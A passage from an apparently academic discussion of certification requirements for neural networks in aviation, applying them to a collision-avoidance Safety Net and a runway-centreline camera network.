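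Certifiers could ask developers to record the networks they rejected, which would extend Paterson and colleagues' log. If developers also kept the weights of these networks, a certifier could run the chosen network on every input that made a rejected one fail. The weights of small networks take little storage. However, passing these tests would prove little, because the chosen network may have different faults.

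A limit on how far a network's loss may be from the lowest possible is the weakest candidate. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) considers proofs of convergence to a global minimum generally inapplicable, because the optimisation is so complex and its outcome so random. The tests against rival networks described earlier rarely give a useful upper limit on this distance either. The requirement could even do harm, because a network closer to the minimum may rely more on style patterns, which can help to lower the loss on a fixed set of images without helping on new ones.

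Certifiers could also require developers to document the cause of each failed check. This takes engineers' time, and a failure can have several causes acting together. Developers should have to support their explanation with evidence, even if it is plausible. If they blame poor training, for instance, they should produce a network of the same size that passes the check.

Finally, certifiers could require full re-verification after any retraining. Checking only the corrected inputs is inadequate because retraining can introduce new failures. Re-verifying small networks mostly takes computing time, while camera networks may also need new test images. Operating experience from before retraining does not automatically count for the retrained network, because Zhao and colleagues assume in their calculation that the failure probability stays constant.

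### Applying the requirements to two components

The first component is a Safety Net for vertical collision avoidance, which stores the correct advisory for every grid state where its networks give the wrong one. The second is the network in Paul and colleagues' hypothetical system, which uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown.

| Requirement | Origin | Safety Net | Runway camera |
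|---|---|---|---|
| Declared runs, all reported | Inference from seed experiments | No effect | Affects how much testing is enough |
| Separate test data | Paterson and colleagues, Paul and colleagues | Unnecessary | Essential |
| Record of rejected networks | Extension of a published proposal | No effect | May reveal a shared fault |
| Limit on distance from best loss | Adapted from tests of training quality | No effect | No effect |
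| Cause of each failed check | Inference from diagnostic methods | No effect | May restrict where the system can operate |
| Full re-verification | Inference from retraining experiments | Essential | Essential |

#### The complete table

The Safety Net rounds every measurement to a grid point, so its networks' behaviour is fully specified and evidence about training would add nothing. Separate test data would add nothing either, and Paul and colleagues also make an exception to the need for it when the data completely capture the operating conditions. Certifiers would still need evidence that the table and the rounding are safe, but training records can't provide it.

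After every retraining, however, developers must rerun the exhaustive check and rebuild the exception table, even if the networks have improved. Suppose retraining raises the share of correct states from 97.77% to 98.5%. About 550,000 states are still wrong, and some of them may be states that the old networks got right. The old exception table has no entries for those, so the system would give wrong advisories.

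These conclusions depend on the stored exceptions. If developers used the networks alone and proved only the ten safety properties, most of the networks' behaviour would be unspecified, and the other requirements would matter again.

#### The runway camera

For the camera network, the test results are the main evidence, so certifiers need to know how developers chose the network and whether the test images influenced the choice. They should also ask for results by condition, because the average doesn't show how much these differ. The network's average loss on test images was about 6.4, but its loss was 15.7 at night and 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies.

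If the night result fails a requirement, the decision depends partly on the cause. A shortage of night images probably isn't the cause, because they make up a quarter of the 179,327 training images. A network trained only on night images did even worse on the night tests, with a loss of 21.6. If the two networks have the same design, size alone cannot explain that loss, because the network trained on all conditions did better on the same tests. The night-only network may have trained poorly or overfitted the night training images, and comparing the two networks' losses on those images would help to show which.

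The 15.7 needs a separate explanation, which may be that the network receives only 128 brightness values per image and these don't contain enough information at night. In that case further training would not help, and developers would have to give the network more detailed images or exclude night landings from the operational design domain. A certifier could then approve the system for daylight only, if the rest of the evidence was sufficient.

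Certifiers could also use training records to assess the safeguards around the network. In Paul and colleagues' design, three cameras each have their own perception unit, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Like the paired sign classifiers described earlier, this safeguard fails if the units make the same errors. Training records would show whether the units share a network or training images. If they do, a certifier could require an independent source of position before relying on the comparison.
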